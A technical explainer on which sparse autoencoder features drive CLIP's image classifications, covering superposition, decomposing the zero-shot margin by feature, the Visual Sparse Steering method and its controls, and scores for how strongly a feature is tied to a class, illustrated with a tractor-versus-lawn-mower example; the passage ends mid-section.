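# Which sparse autoencoder features matter for classification, and how to select them

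## Sparse features, image classifiers and steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a list of features, only a few of which are active for any given input. Many of these features match something a person can name, such as a wheel, a patch of grass or a colour. Researchers developed SAEs mostly to study what language models represent. More recently, they have also trained SAEs on image models and begun to change the features as well as read them. Raising or lowering a feature may change the model's answer. An SAE has thousands of features, and dozens are active for a single photograph, but its training does not identify which ones determine the class the model assigns to that photograph.

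### From neurons to features

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long vector of numbers, called the activation, and each number is the output of one neuron. Trying to interpret a network by finding out which inputs excite each neuron often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The 2020 essay *Zoom In* describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, not to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between layers harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, there are 25 possible connections between meanings but only one weight.

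One concept can also be spread across many neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, a neuron that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. According to the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), features correspond to almost orthogonal directions in activation space, not to single neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly orthogonal directions, but for exponentially many almost orthogonal ones. Because these directions overlap slightly, a readout along one also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. This interference is low when few features are active at once. Superposition is not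 the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that they also appear when orthogonal feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. In both cases it makes sense to look for directions instead of neurons, as an SAE does.

### The top-k sparse autoencoder

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers. The SAE encodes it as a longer vector $c$ with one number per feature, and then decodes $c$ back into an approximation of $x$:

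$$c = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})), \qquad \tilde{x} = W_{dec}\,c + b_{pre}$$

The encoder first subtracts $b_{pre}$, a learned centre that starts out as the average activation. Multiplying by the matrix $W_{enc}$ then gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all the others to zero. What remains is the activation $c_i$ of each feature, and a feature "fires" on an input when its $c_i$ is not zero. In the decoder, column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$, so the reconstruction is the centre plus a weighted sum of a few directions:

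$$\tilde{x} = b_{pre} + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the matrices and the centre to minimise the squared error $\|x - \tilde{x}\|^2$. This objective does not use class labels or any information about what the larger network later does with $x$.

This recipe comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which studied language models. Earlier SAEs kept their codes sparse with a penalty on the total activation, which also shrank every active feature towards zero. TopK fixes the number of active features, so it needs no penalty. Large SAEs also tend to accumulate dead features, which stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they took no countermeasures, and reduced the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4 activations. They state that good reconstruction is not the end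 goal. An infinitely wide SAE with a single active feature could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it.

SAEs for image classifiers are much smaller. Most of the direct evidence on classification comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) expands CLIP's 768-dimensional activations into 3,072 features, with 64 active per image for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and 256 for ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into smaller patches. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses 49,152 features on ViT-B/32, with 64, 128 or 256 active.

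There is decent evidence that SAE features on CLIP are more focused on a single concept than neurons are. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a neuron or feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. In each of the five CLIP layers tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature reached 1.00 in the widest SAEs. Extra width explains at most part of this gap, since about 90% of the features still beat the original neurons in an SAE with no more features than the layer has neurons. When human raters chose which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing, they agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Sparser SAEs had more focused features but captured less of the variance in the activations, 31.3% with one active feature per image compared with 74.9% with 50.

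None of this shows whether the classifier uses a feature. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a scale from being present in the activation to explaining the network's computation, and a feature that people can describe well may support only a claim near the bottom of that scale. They also report other researchers' finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An SAE may also split one concept among several features. A readable name is therefore a reason to test a feature, but only weak evidence that the feature matters for a class.

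### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map images and texts to vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training raises the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one) between an image and its own text, and lowers it between an image and the texts of other images in the same batch.

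CLIP can classify images into any list of classes with no further training. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a tractor", and CLIP encodes the sentence. It then assigns an image to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP has seen no labelled examples from the task. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Using the template instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5.

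As Radford and colleagues note, the last step is an ordinary linear classifier. Its weights are the text embeddings, scaled to length one, and it has no bias term. The text encoder effectively generates a new classifier for every list of class names. Because the classifier is linear, each direction in the image embedding has a computable effect on the relative scores of two classes, which is useful for selecting features.

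### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activation at run time to change its output, while leaving its weights fixed. The basic method is to add a vector to the activation at some layer and run the remaining layers as usual.

Early work on steering used language models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes a steering vector by running the model on two contrasting prompts, taking the difference between the two activations, and multiplying it by a coefficient that sets the strength. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) instead averages the activations over a set of texts with the wanted property and subtracts the average over a sample of training text. Both methods require someone to supply examples of what they want more of.

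An SAE offers a supply of ready-made directions. To move feature $i$ from its present activation $c_i$ to a new value $c_i'$, one adds a multiple of its decoder direction:

$$x' = x + \sum_i (c_i' - c_i)\, d_i$$

The new values may come from multiplying every active feature by the same factor (uniform amplification) or each feature by its own factor (selective amplification). Chatzoudis and colleagues build their steering vector for CLIP by decoding the features before and after the change and taking the difference, which cancels $b_{pre}$. They add a multiple of this difference to the original activation $x$ and rescale the result to the length of $x$. Because they keep $x$ instead of replacing it with $\tilde{x}$, they also keep whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

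### The margin, feature by feature

Suppose CLIP has to choose between tractor and lawn mower. Write $t_T$ and $t_M$ for the two text embeddings at length one, and $x$ for the image embedding. The difference between the two cosine similarities is

$$\frac{x \cdot t_T}{\|x\|} - \frac{x \cdot t_M}{\|x\|} = \frac{x \cdot (t_T - t_M)}{\|x\|}$$

The length $\|x\|$ is positive, so it cannot change which class wins, and we can drop it. What is left is the margin, $x \cdot (t_T - t_M)$: positive for tractor, negative for lawn mower. Now replace $x$ with its reconstruction:

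$$\text{margin} \approx \Big(b_{pre} + \sum_i c_i d_i\Big) \cdot (t_T - t_M) = m_0 + \sum_i c_i g_i$$

Here $m_0 = b_{pre} \cdot (t_T - t_M)$ is the contribution of the centre, which is the same for every image. The quantity $g_i = d_i \cdot (t_T - t_M)$ is how far one unit of feature $i$ pushes the decision towards tractor. It depends on the feature and the pair of classes, but not on the image. Steering feature $i$ from $c_i$ to $c_i'$ shifts the margin by $(c_i' - c_i)\,g_i$.

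The formula omits the reconstruction error, which adds $(x - \tilde{x}) \cdot (t_T - t_M)$ to the true margin. This term may not be small. The top-k SAE trained on CLIP's image representation in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) leaves 22% of the variance unexplained. The error affects the margin only through its component along $t_T - t_M$, which can change the decision when the margin is small.

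Layers after the SAE make the formula a rougher approximation. Chatzoudis and colleagues apply their SAE to the class token, a vector that CLIP's image encoder processes alongside the image patch vectors and uses to produce the embedding. A linear projection $P$ and layer normalisation come between the SAE and the embedding. The sum still holds under the projection if we replace $d_i$ with $P d_i$. Layer normalisation, however, recentres and rescales the vector by amounts that depend on all of its entries, so changing one feature slightly alters the weight of every other.

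For an SAE trained on an earlier layer, the approximation can fail completely. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, separate a layer's direct contribution to the final embedding from its indirect effects through later layers. When they replaced the direct contributions of all but the last four attention layers with their averages over ImageNet images, accuracy barely changed. A feature from an early layer therefore probably acts mostly through later layers. Its dot product with the class vectors measures only the direct effect and may have little to do with the total effect. Measuring the total effect requires changing the feature and running the rest of the network.

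### An example with four features

On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of tiny photographs in 100 classes, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/32 recognised only 55% of the tractors, and that its most common mistake was to label them lawn mowers. The example below illustrates this confusion with invented numbers and a very small SAE. Image A shows a red tractor in a field. Four features are active on it, the readout is linear, and the reconstruction is perfect. The centre contributes $m_0 = -0.5$, a slight lean towards lawn mower before any features are added.

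| Feature | Activation on image A ($c$) | Push towards tractor per unit ($g$) | Fires on, of 100 tractor images | Fires on, of 100 mower images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 6 | −0.1 | 90 | 95 |
| Red paint | 3 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Large rear wheel | 2 | +0.3 | 85 | 5 |
| Cab | 1 | +0.4 | 40 | 1 |

Grass contributes 6 × (−0.1) = −0.6, red paint nothing, the rear wheel +0.6 and the cab +0.4. The margin is

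$$-0.5 - 0.6 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = -0.1$$

and CLIP calls the tractor a lawn mower.

The columns rank the features differently. Grass is by far the most active feature on the image, but it fires on nearly every image in both classes and pushes the classifier slightly in the wrong direction. Red paint is four times as common among the tractors as among the mowers, but it has no effect on the classifier's choice between the two. The cab has the strongest push per unit but is missing from most tractor images. Morelli and colleagues illustrate their method with a very similar case, in which CLIP mistakes a fire truck for a pickup truck. They aim to strengthen the "ladder" feature and weaken the "red paint" feature, which both vehicles share, but they do this by retraining the model rather than by steering.

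Image A's margin must rise by just over 0.1 to correct the answer. Raising the rear wheel feature from 2 to 2.5 adds 0.15, and lowering grass from 6 to 4 adds 0.2, so either change is enough. Doubling red paint has no effect. But knowing that the margin should rise requires the true label, which isn't available at test time. The same push towards tractor would turn a correct answer into a wrong one for a photograph of a mower with a slightly negative margin. Choosing which features to change therefore requires evidence about them that is available before the label is known.

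## Important for reconstruction versus important for the decision

A feature can be important because the reconstruction is poor without it or because the classifier gives a different answer without it. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Sparse Steering (VS2)*, the revised version of their 2025 paper on CLIP, call the mismatch between the two a gap between reconstruction saliency and task saliency. A feature's activation is the easiest evidence to get, since the encoder supplies it for every image without any labels, but the most active features are not necessarily the most important in either sense.

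An SAE is trained only to minimise reconstruction error. It does this best by capturing whatever makes up most of the activation, which for a photograph may include background, texture and pose. But a choice between two classes depends only on what separates them. If this argument is right, ranking features by activation is not the same as ranking them by relevance to the decision. Some steps in the argument have better evidence than others.

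### What the training objective leaves open

Training an SAE for reconstruction alone can lose information the classifier needs, because the reconstruction is imperfect. The SAEs that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained for individual datasets leave 12% to 30% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The loss depends on the length of the error and not on its direction, so an error along the direction that separates tractors from mowers adds no more to the loss than any other error of the same length.

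*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can be equally accurate and equally sparse but preserve different information. The proof uses two inputs with two coordinates each. One reconstruction distorts the first coordinate and the other distorts the second. Both have the same squared error (0.25 in a worked case) and one active feature per input. A linear readout (a simple model that predicts some variable from the activation) does worse only if it relies on the distorted coordinate.

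The same thing happens in a real language model. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each SAE with 16,384 features and about 32 active at a time. One SAE in each pair had an extra loss term that penalised changes in the predictions of linear readouts. This term reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6% to 11.4% without worsening reconstruction. So an ordinary SAE loses some readable information that another SAE of the same size keeps. The gain was uneven, with 67% to 69% of randomly drawn readouts clearly improved. Deshpande also refitted each readout to the reconstruction, whereas in zero-shot CLIP the text embeddings fix the readout in advance. On one test of GPT-2's own behaviour, where nothing was refitted, the SAEs with the extra term did worse than the ordinary ones.

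Experiments on CLIP give more direct evidence. In *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), adding a group-sparsity term to the loss of an SAE for CLIP ViT-L/14 raised the reconstruction error on ImageNet from 0.155 to 0.176, but zero-shot accuracy with the SAE rose from 38.9% to 45.0%. Chatzoudis and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with PASS, a variant that uses class labels to train the SAE. Which errors are harmless depends on the task, however. When the task was to find the right caption for an image, the group-sparsity term lowered the share of correct first choices from 18.2% to 14.2%.

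### What makes up most of an activation

Deshpande's analysis also explains why squared error favours directions with a lot of variation. Suppose a compression method can keep only a fixed number of directions from a set of activations. Leaving out a direction with total squared variation $s$ adds $s$ to the reconstruction error. If all possible prediction targets count equally, the cost to linear readouts is instead

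$$\left(\frac{s}{s+\kappa}\right)^2$$

where $\kappa$ reflects how strongly the readouts penalise large weights. This cost never exceeds one. With $\kappa = 1$, leaving out a direction with $s = 100$ costs the reconstruction 25 times as much as leaving out one with $s = 4$, but it costs the readouts only about 1.5 times as much (0.98 against 0.64). Both costs rise with $s$, so they still put the directions in the same order. The order changes only if some targets count for more than others, and that requires information about the task.

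Background is one source of variation that may have little to do with the class. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained classifiers on filtered images from Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes. Test accuracy was 45% when they kept only the directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only the low-variance directions that explain 20%. Reconstruction and classification were well aligned on images without backgrounds. They were less aligned on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has similar images but only ten classes, and less still on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more realistic images.

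For CLIP this is only an analogy. An SAE reconstructs CLIP's activation, not the pixels, and the layers before it may already have discarded much of the background. But some non-object information survives. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 30,000 features on CLIP's final class token and found features for "clipart" and "game rendering", which describe the style of an image. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that active features may represent background, texture and pose, but they did not measure this.

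Reconstruction also favours features that occur often. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. When some features were more common than others, a top-k SAE recovered 43% of all features and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. When all features were equally common, one SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features. An SAE may therefore never learn a rare but decisive feature, such as the cab in the tractor example, and ranking the features it did learn cannot add it.

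### What separates two classes

For CLIP, the claim that a decision depends only on what separates the classes is close to a mathematical fact. The margin between tractor and lawn mower is $x \cdot (t_T - t_M)$, so any part of the image embedding $x$ at right angles to $t_T - t_M$ has no effect on the choice. The same holds for more than two classes. The differences between 100 text embeddings span at most 99 dimensions, while the class token of ViT-B/32 has 768. If we ignore layer normalisation, an SAE for CIFAR-100 has to reconstruct at least 669 dimensions that cannot affect the answer.

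However, counting dimensions does not tell us how much of the variation lies in them, and much of it could lie in the 99 that matter. The count also rules out fewer dimensions when there are 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet. CLIP projects the class token of ViT-B/32 from 768 dimensions to 512, so at least 256 dimensions cannot affect the answer, but all the others might.

A classifier can also separate classes using features that have nothing to do with the object, so a background feature is irrelevant only if the classifier ignores it. Grass affects the margin in the tractor example, and Dreyer and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier built on CLIP that relied on the red or pink hue of the background.

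### How well activation predicts influence

In the linear formula, feature $i$ contributes $c_i g_i$ to the margin. Ranking features by their activation $c_i$ alone therefore works well if the pushes $g_i$ are similar in size and badly if they vary a lot. On image A, the grass feature has six times the activation of the cab feature, but its contribution is only one and a half times as large and has the opposite sign.

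Dreyer and colleagues tested several rankings on 5,000 ImageNet images from 100 classes, using CLIP ViT-L/14. They zeroed each image's active features one by one, starting from the top of the ranking, and tracked the similarity between the image and its class name. A better ranking makes the similarity fall faster, so the area under the curve is smaller. The area was about 25 for a random order, about 20 for ranking by activation, and about 17 for ranking by activation times gradient, a form of attribution. Activation is clearly better than chance, but the gradient adds information that activation lacks.

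This test may also make activation look better than it is. It measures the similarity to one class name, but classification depends on the difference between the similarities to two. If a feature like red paint raises the similarity to "tractor" and "lawn mower" equally, the test would count it as influential even though it cannot change the choice between them.

The difference is larger in a language model. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 9B Instruct with an SAE, using reading-comprehension questions that the model answered correctly. They ranked the features in two ways, by average activation and by activation multiplied by the gradient of the model's answer, and zeroed the top features in each ranking.

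| Features zeroed | Still correct, ranked by activation | Still correct, ranked by gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

The two rankings barely differed at the bottom. Under either ranking, more than 98% of the answers remained correct after the 30 lowest-ranked features were zeroed. It is therefore fairly safe, at least in this model, to ignore features with low activation, but high activation is a weak reason to choose a feature.

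Dreyer and colleagues found that, across CLIP features, activation strength had a correlation of 0.75 with how visually similar a feature's top images were. The most active features therefore tend to be the easiest to name, so a list of them will look sensible whether or not they affect the decision.

### Why the rankings might still agree

One reply is that CLIP, unlike a pixel autoencoder, learned from captions, which mostly describe the things in a picture. If CLIP's final layer mainly represents those things, then the features that reconstruct it best should also be good at telling classes apart. Chatzoudis and colleagues hypothesize a mild version of this, that learning to reconstruct is to some extent enough to find features that matter for classification.

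*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) offers some evidence that a few features can be enough to identify an image's class, at least on some datasets. CLIP classified images from reconstructions that used only the top 1, 5, 10 or 50 of an SAE's features. With 10 or 50 features, SAE-based versions beat ordinary CLIP on two of eleven datasets, EuroSAT (satellite photographs) and DTD (textures). DTD is a favourable case because its classes are textures.

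Features that help CLIP match images to captions may not help separate two particular classes. A caption may mention a field, red paint or that the picture is clipart. CLIP's training encourages it to represent all of these, but none of them distinguishes a tractor from a lawn mower. The features useful for the two tasks should overlap most when the classes differ in things people usually write about, and less when the classes share most of those things, as similar bird species do.

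### Visual Sparse Steering

VS2 takes the optimistic view and applies uniform amplification. It needs a top-k SAE trained on unlabelled images from the dataset's training split. For each test image, it encodes the activation $x$, here CLIP's final class token, and multiplies all the active features by a factor $\gamma$, for example 1.5. Decoding the result and subtracting the plain reconstruction $\tilde{x}$ gives the steering vector

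$$v = (\gamma - 1)\sum_i c_i d_i$$

VS2 adds $\lambda v$ to $x$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and rescales the sum to the length of $x$.

CLIP then classifies the image as usual. The method needs no labels or gradients at test time and adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

The formula for $v$ can be simplified. The sum $\sum_i c_i d_i$ is just $\tilde{x} - b_{pre}$. If we write $a = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$, the steered activation before rescaling is

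$$x' = x + a(\tilde{x} - b_{pre}) = x + a(x - b_{pre}) + a(\tilde{x} - x)$$

The term $a(x - b_{pre})$ moves the activation directly away from the centre. The term $a(\tilde{x} - x)$ is the reconstruction error, scaled by $a$. The two settings $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ matter only through $a$, so there is only one setting to tune.

With perfect reconstruction, the error term disappears and the result no longer depends on the individual features. Amplifying all features uniformly then only moves the activation away from $b_{pre}$, which starts out as the average activation. This doesn't select any features, and we could do the same without an SAE. Chatzoudis and colleagues also make this connection and describe VS2 as centroid-deviation steering, where the centroid is the average.

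Moving away from the average can still help. In the linear formula, the margin changes from $m_0 + \sum_i c_i g_i$ to

$$m_0 + (1 + a)\sum_i c_i g_i$$

The features gain weight relative to $m_0$, a bias towards one class that is the same for every image. If CLIP favours "lawn mower" whatever the picture shows, this weakens that bias. But every feature gains weight by the same factor, including misleading ones.

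### Uniform amplification on two tractors

Image A from the earlier example has $m_0 = -0.5$, and its features contribute +0.4 in total: −0.6 from grass and +1.0 from the wheel and cab together. With $a = 0.5$ the margin becomes

$$-0.5 + 1.5 \times 0.4 = +0.1$$

and CLIP correctly answers "tractor". The final rescaling multiplies the margin by a positive number, so it cannot change the answer.

Image B shows the same tractor in a larger field, with a grass activation of 12 instead of 6. Grass now contributes −1.2 and the features together −0.2, so the original margin is −0.7. With $a = 0.5$ it becomes

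$$-0.5 + 1.5 \times (-0.2) = -0.8$$

Uniform amplification makes the mistake worse, and a larger $a$ would make it worse still. The useful features are present, but the grass feature outweighs them. Selective amplification can correct the answer by doubling only the wheel and cab features.

| Change | Margin on image A | Margin on image B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Uniform amplification, $a = 0.5$ | +0.1 | −0.8 |
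| Doubling only wheel and cab | +0.9 | +0.3 |

Here we chose the wheel and the cab because we knew the image showed a tractor. VS2 doesn't need this knowledge because it doesn't select features.

### Results on three benchmarks

Chatzoudis and colleagues tested VS2 on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200, which has photographs of 200 bird species. They compared it with two simpler uses of the same SAE that replace CLIP's activation instead of adding to it. The table's top row gives the accuracy of ordinary zero-shot CLIP in per cent, and the other rows give changes from that in percentage points. B/32 and B/16 are the two versions of CLIP.

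| Activation given to CLIP's last step | CIFAR-100 B/32 | CIFAR-100 B/16 | CUB-200 B/32 | CUB-200 B/16 | Tiny-ImageNet B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.07 | 63.96 | 51.76 | 55.06 | 56.64 | 61.08 |
| Plain reconstruction | −2.85 | −0.54 | −3.68 | −3.63 | −20.31 | −6.24 |
| Reconstruction with features × 1.5 | +1.62 | +2.85 | −2.35 | −1.78 | −17.15 | −2.27 |
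| VS2 | +3.45 | +4.12 | +0.93 | +1.08 | +1.50 | +1.84 |

VS2 improved accuracy in all six cases, by 0.93 to 4.12 points, while the plain reconstruction reduced it in every case. On Tiny-ImageNet, the reconstruction lost 20 points even though that SAE left at most 30% of the variance unexplained. This is the best evidence on CLIP that a modest reconstruction error can remove much of the information the classifier needs. VS2 avoids this loss by keeping the original activation.

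The gains were smallest on the birds, which fits the idea that features chosen for reconstruction help less when classes look alike. But with the larger ViT-L/14, the gains were largest on the birds, at 1.76 points, compared with 1.64 on CIFAR-100 and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Some classes changed much more than the average. VS2 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100's tractors from 55% to 80% and on forests, which CLIP often labelled pine trees, from 35% to 58%. Other classes lost accuracy, though the largest losses were smaller than the largest gains. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that VS2 amplifies the evidence in the image that separates the right class from its closest rival. But reducing a constant bias towards "lawn mower" would also correct tractor images that CLIP had narrowly misclassified, even if no feature mattered more than any other.

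### Would it work without the SAE?

One could decide between these explanations by moving each activation away from the average without an SAE and measuring how much of the gain remains. Chatzoudis and colleagues report no such control. They compare VS2 with reconstructions, with other methods that adapt CLIP at test time, and with a method that builds its features from a fixed vocabulary.

An earlier method comes close to being that control. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*, subtract half of the average image representation from each image, and half of the average text representation from each text. They estimate the averages from 100 unlabelled samples. VS2 with perfect reconstruction does almost the same to the image, because

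$$x + a(x - b_{pre}) = (1 + a)\Big(x - \frac{a}{1 + a}\,b_{pre}\Big)$$

and the rescaling removes the factor $(1 + a)$. The best setting on CIFAR-100 was $\lambda = 2.1$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, so $a$ is 1.05 and the fraction of $b_{pre}$ to subtract is 0.51. Chatzoudis and colleagues thus arrived by tuning at nearly the same fraction that Zhou and colleagues had derived from CLIP's training objective.

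With CLIP ViT-B/32, this subtraction raised accuracy from 63.9% to 65.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.0% to 61.6% on ImageNet, but lowered it from 58.6% to 57.5% on Stanford Cars, a benchmark of car models. The CIFAR-100 gain of 1.6 points is about half of VS2's gain with the same version of CLIP. With ViT-B/16, a milder version of the subtraction gained 3.4 points on top of averaging over several crops of each image, close to VS2's 4.12. These comparisons are rough, since the baselines differ and Zhou and colleagues also change the text representations, but they make it likely that a good part of VS2's gain comes from moving away from the average.

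The results table supports this. Multiplying the features by 1.5 before decoding moves the reconstruction away from $b_{pre}$, and this beat the plain reconstruction in all six cases, by 1.3 to 4.5 points. VS2's accuracy also varied little with the choice of SAE, staying between 64.10% and 64.61% across 13 SAEs of different widths, with 64 to 512 active features.

The average cosine similarity between the steering vectors of two SAEs ranged from 0.14 to 0.96, although the vectors should be nearly parallel if all these SAEs reconstruct well and have the same centre. Perhaps training shifted $b_{pre}$ to different places in different SAEs. A proper control would therefore have to test both the true average and each SAE's learned centre.

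### Why zeroing every feature proves little

Besides amplifying features, Chatzoudis and colleagues tried zeroing all the active ones. Accuracy fell from 61.07% to 1.71% on CIFAR-100 and from 56.64% to 16.11% on Tiny-ImageNet. When they reversed the sign of the features, accuracy fell to 0.06% and 0.82%, respectively. They conclude that the features are essential for classification.

The features as a group clearly matter for the decision, but that is almost guaranteed. With every feature at zero, the decoder returns $b_{pre}$ for every image, so the classifier always gives the same answer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally common classes, that answer is right 1% of the time. In the tractor example, every image would have a margin of −0.5 and CLIP would label it a lawn mower. The result would be the same whether all the active features mattered or only two. Red paint is among the zeroed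 features, and zeroing it alone changes nothing. To learn which features matter, one has to remove them separately or in small groups, as Dreyer and colleagues did.

The Tiny-ImageNet figure is more informative because constant answers would score only 0.5% there. The remaining 16% must therefore come from information about the image that was not in the zeroed features, most likely from the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This is consistent with the 20-point loss from using the plain reconstruction on the same dataset.

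### Skipping steering when reconstruction fails

The derivation also predicts when VS2 should fail. Its steering vector contains a useful part, $a(x - b_{pre})$, and an error, $a(\tilde{x} - x)$. If $b_{pre}$ is close to the average activation, the FVU is the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the useful part. An FVU of 0.21 means that the error is 46% as long as the useful part. If the FVU is above 1, the error is longer than the useful part, and the SAE reconstructs the activation worse than the average would.

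Chatzoudis and colleagues tested this by training one general SAE on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet together.

| Dataset | Approximate FVU | Change with B/32 | Change with B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.21 | +3.56 | +4.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.44 | +3.09 | +2.75 |
| CUB-200 | 1.93 | −2.95 | −5.84 |

On CUB-200, the error was about 1.4 times as long as the useful part, and steering did harm, even though the SAE's training data included the birds. They made up only a small share of that data, and an SAE that favours what is common in its data may have had little capacity left for them.

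FVU needs no labels, so it can be used to decide when to steer. Chatzoudis and colleagues apply VS2 to an image if its FVU is below a threshold, and otherwise use ordinary CLIP. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images, such as 99%, falls below it. At 99%, the rule steered only 0.62% of the bird images and brought accuracy back from 48.81% to 51.79%, almost exactly that of ordinary CLIP. On Aircraft, a dataset the SAE was not trained on, steering every image had cut accuracy from 24.87% to 18.57%, and the rule restored it to 24.87%.

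The rule also loses some of the gains from steering. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, steering every image raised accuracy from 78.53% to 79.72%, but applying the rule raised it to only 78.76%. An SAE better matched to the dataset is a more effective remedy. When Chatzoudis and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of six further datasets, including Aircraft, VS2 improved accuracy on all of them by 0.5 to 3 points.

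On EuroSAT, steering lowered accuracy even when it was restricted to images with low FVU. With the strictest threshold, VS2 steered 54% of the images and accuracy was 30.39%, compared with 31.61% for ordinary CLIP and 30.76% for VS2 applied to every image. A low FVU means that the features describe the activation well, but the strongest of them may still favour the wrong class, as with the tractor in the large field.

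## Features associated with a class and with its nearest rivals

VS2 gives every active feature the same factor, so for the tractor in the large field it strengthens the grass features along with the wheel and cab features. To give features different factors, we need evidence of which features go with which class, and labelled images can provide it. If a feature fires on most tractor images and few lawn mower images, it is associated with tractors, regardless of how the classifier uses it. Measuring this association requires only an SAE and labelled images, without gradients or runs of the classifier.

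### Scoring an association

The simplest score is a feature's firing frequency, the share of a class's images on which it fires. Subtracting its frequency in another class gives a contrast between the two. The difference in mean activation also takes strength into account:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{c}_i(\text{tractor}) - \bar{c}_i(\text{mower})$$

Here $\bar{c}_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ over all images of a class, including those where it is zero.

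A further score, label entropy, measures how widely a feature is spread over the classes. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, compute it from the images that activate a feature most. They add up the feature's activation in each class $c$, divide by the total over all classes to get a share $p_c$, and take

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

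The entropy is zero if all the activation comes from one class, and highest if it is spread evenly.

The table shows these scores for the four features of the tractor example, calculated as if each feature always fired with the strength it has on image A. Entropy is measured in bits over all 200 images.

| Feature | Fires on, of 100 tractor images | Difference in firing | Difference in mean activation | Label entropy |
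|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90 | −5 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| Red paint | 80 | +60 | +1.80 | 0.72 |
| Large rear wheel | 85 | +80 | +1.60 | 0.31 |
| Cab | 40 | +39 | +0.39 | 0.17 |

Each score ranks a different feature first. Grass has the highest frequency within tractors, because frequency ignores how often the feature fires on mowers. The wheel has the largest difference in firing between tractors and mowers. Red paint ranks above the wheel on mean activation because it fires with strength 3 and the wheel with strength 2. The cab has the lowest entropy, although it is missing from most tractors. A feature that fired on a single image would have an even lower entropy, zero. Entropy also does not indicate which class a feature belongs to, so a feature found only on mowers would score as well as one found only on tractors.

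A score that doesn't compare classes can therefore mislead. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing a model's weights using an SAE, ranks features by the size of their mean activation within a class. This filters out features that rarely fire, but not those that are just as active in other classes. In the tractor example, it would rank grass first at 5.4, ahead of red paint at 2.4 and the wheel at 1.7.

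Even a good contrast omits the classifier. In the linear formula, the average margin of the tractor images exceeds that of the mower images by

$$\sum_i \Delta_i g_i = 0.03 + 0 + 0.48 + 0.16 \approx 0.67$$

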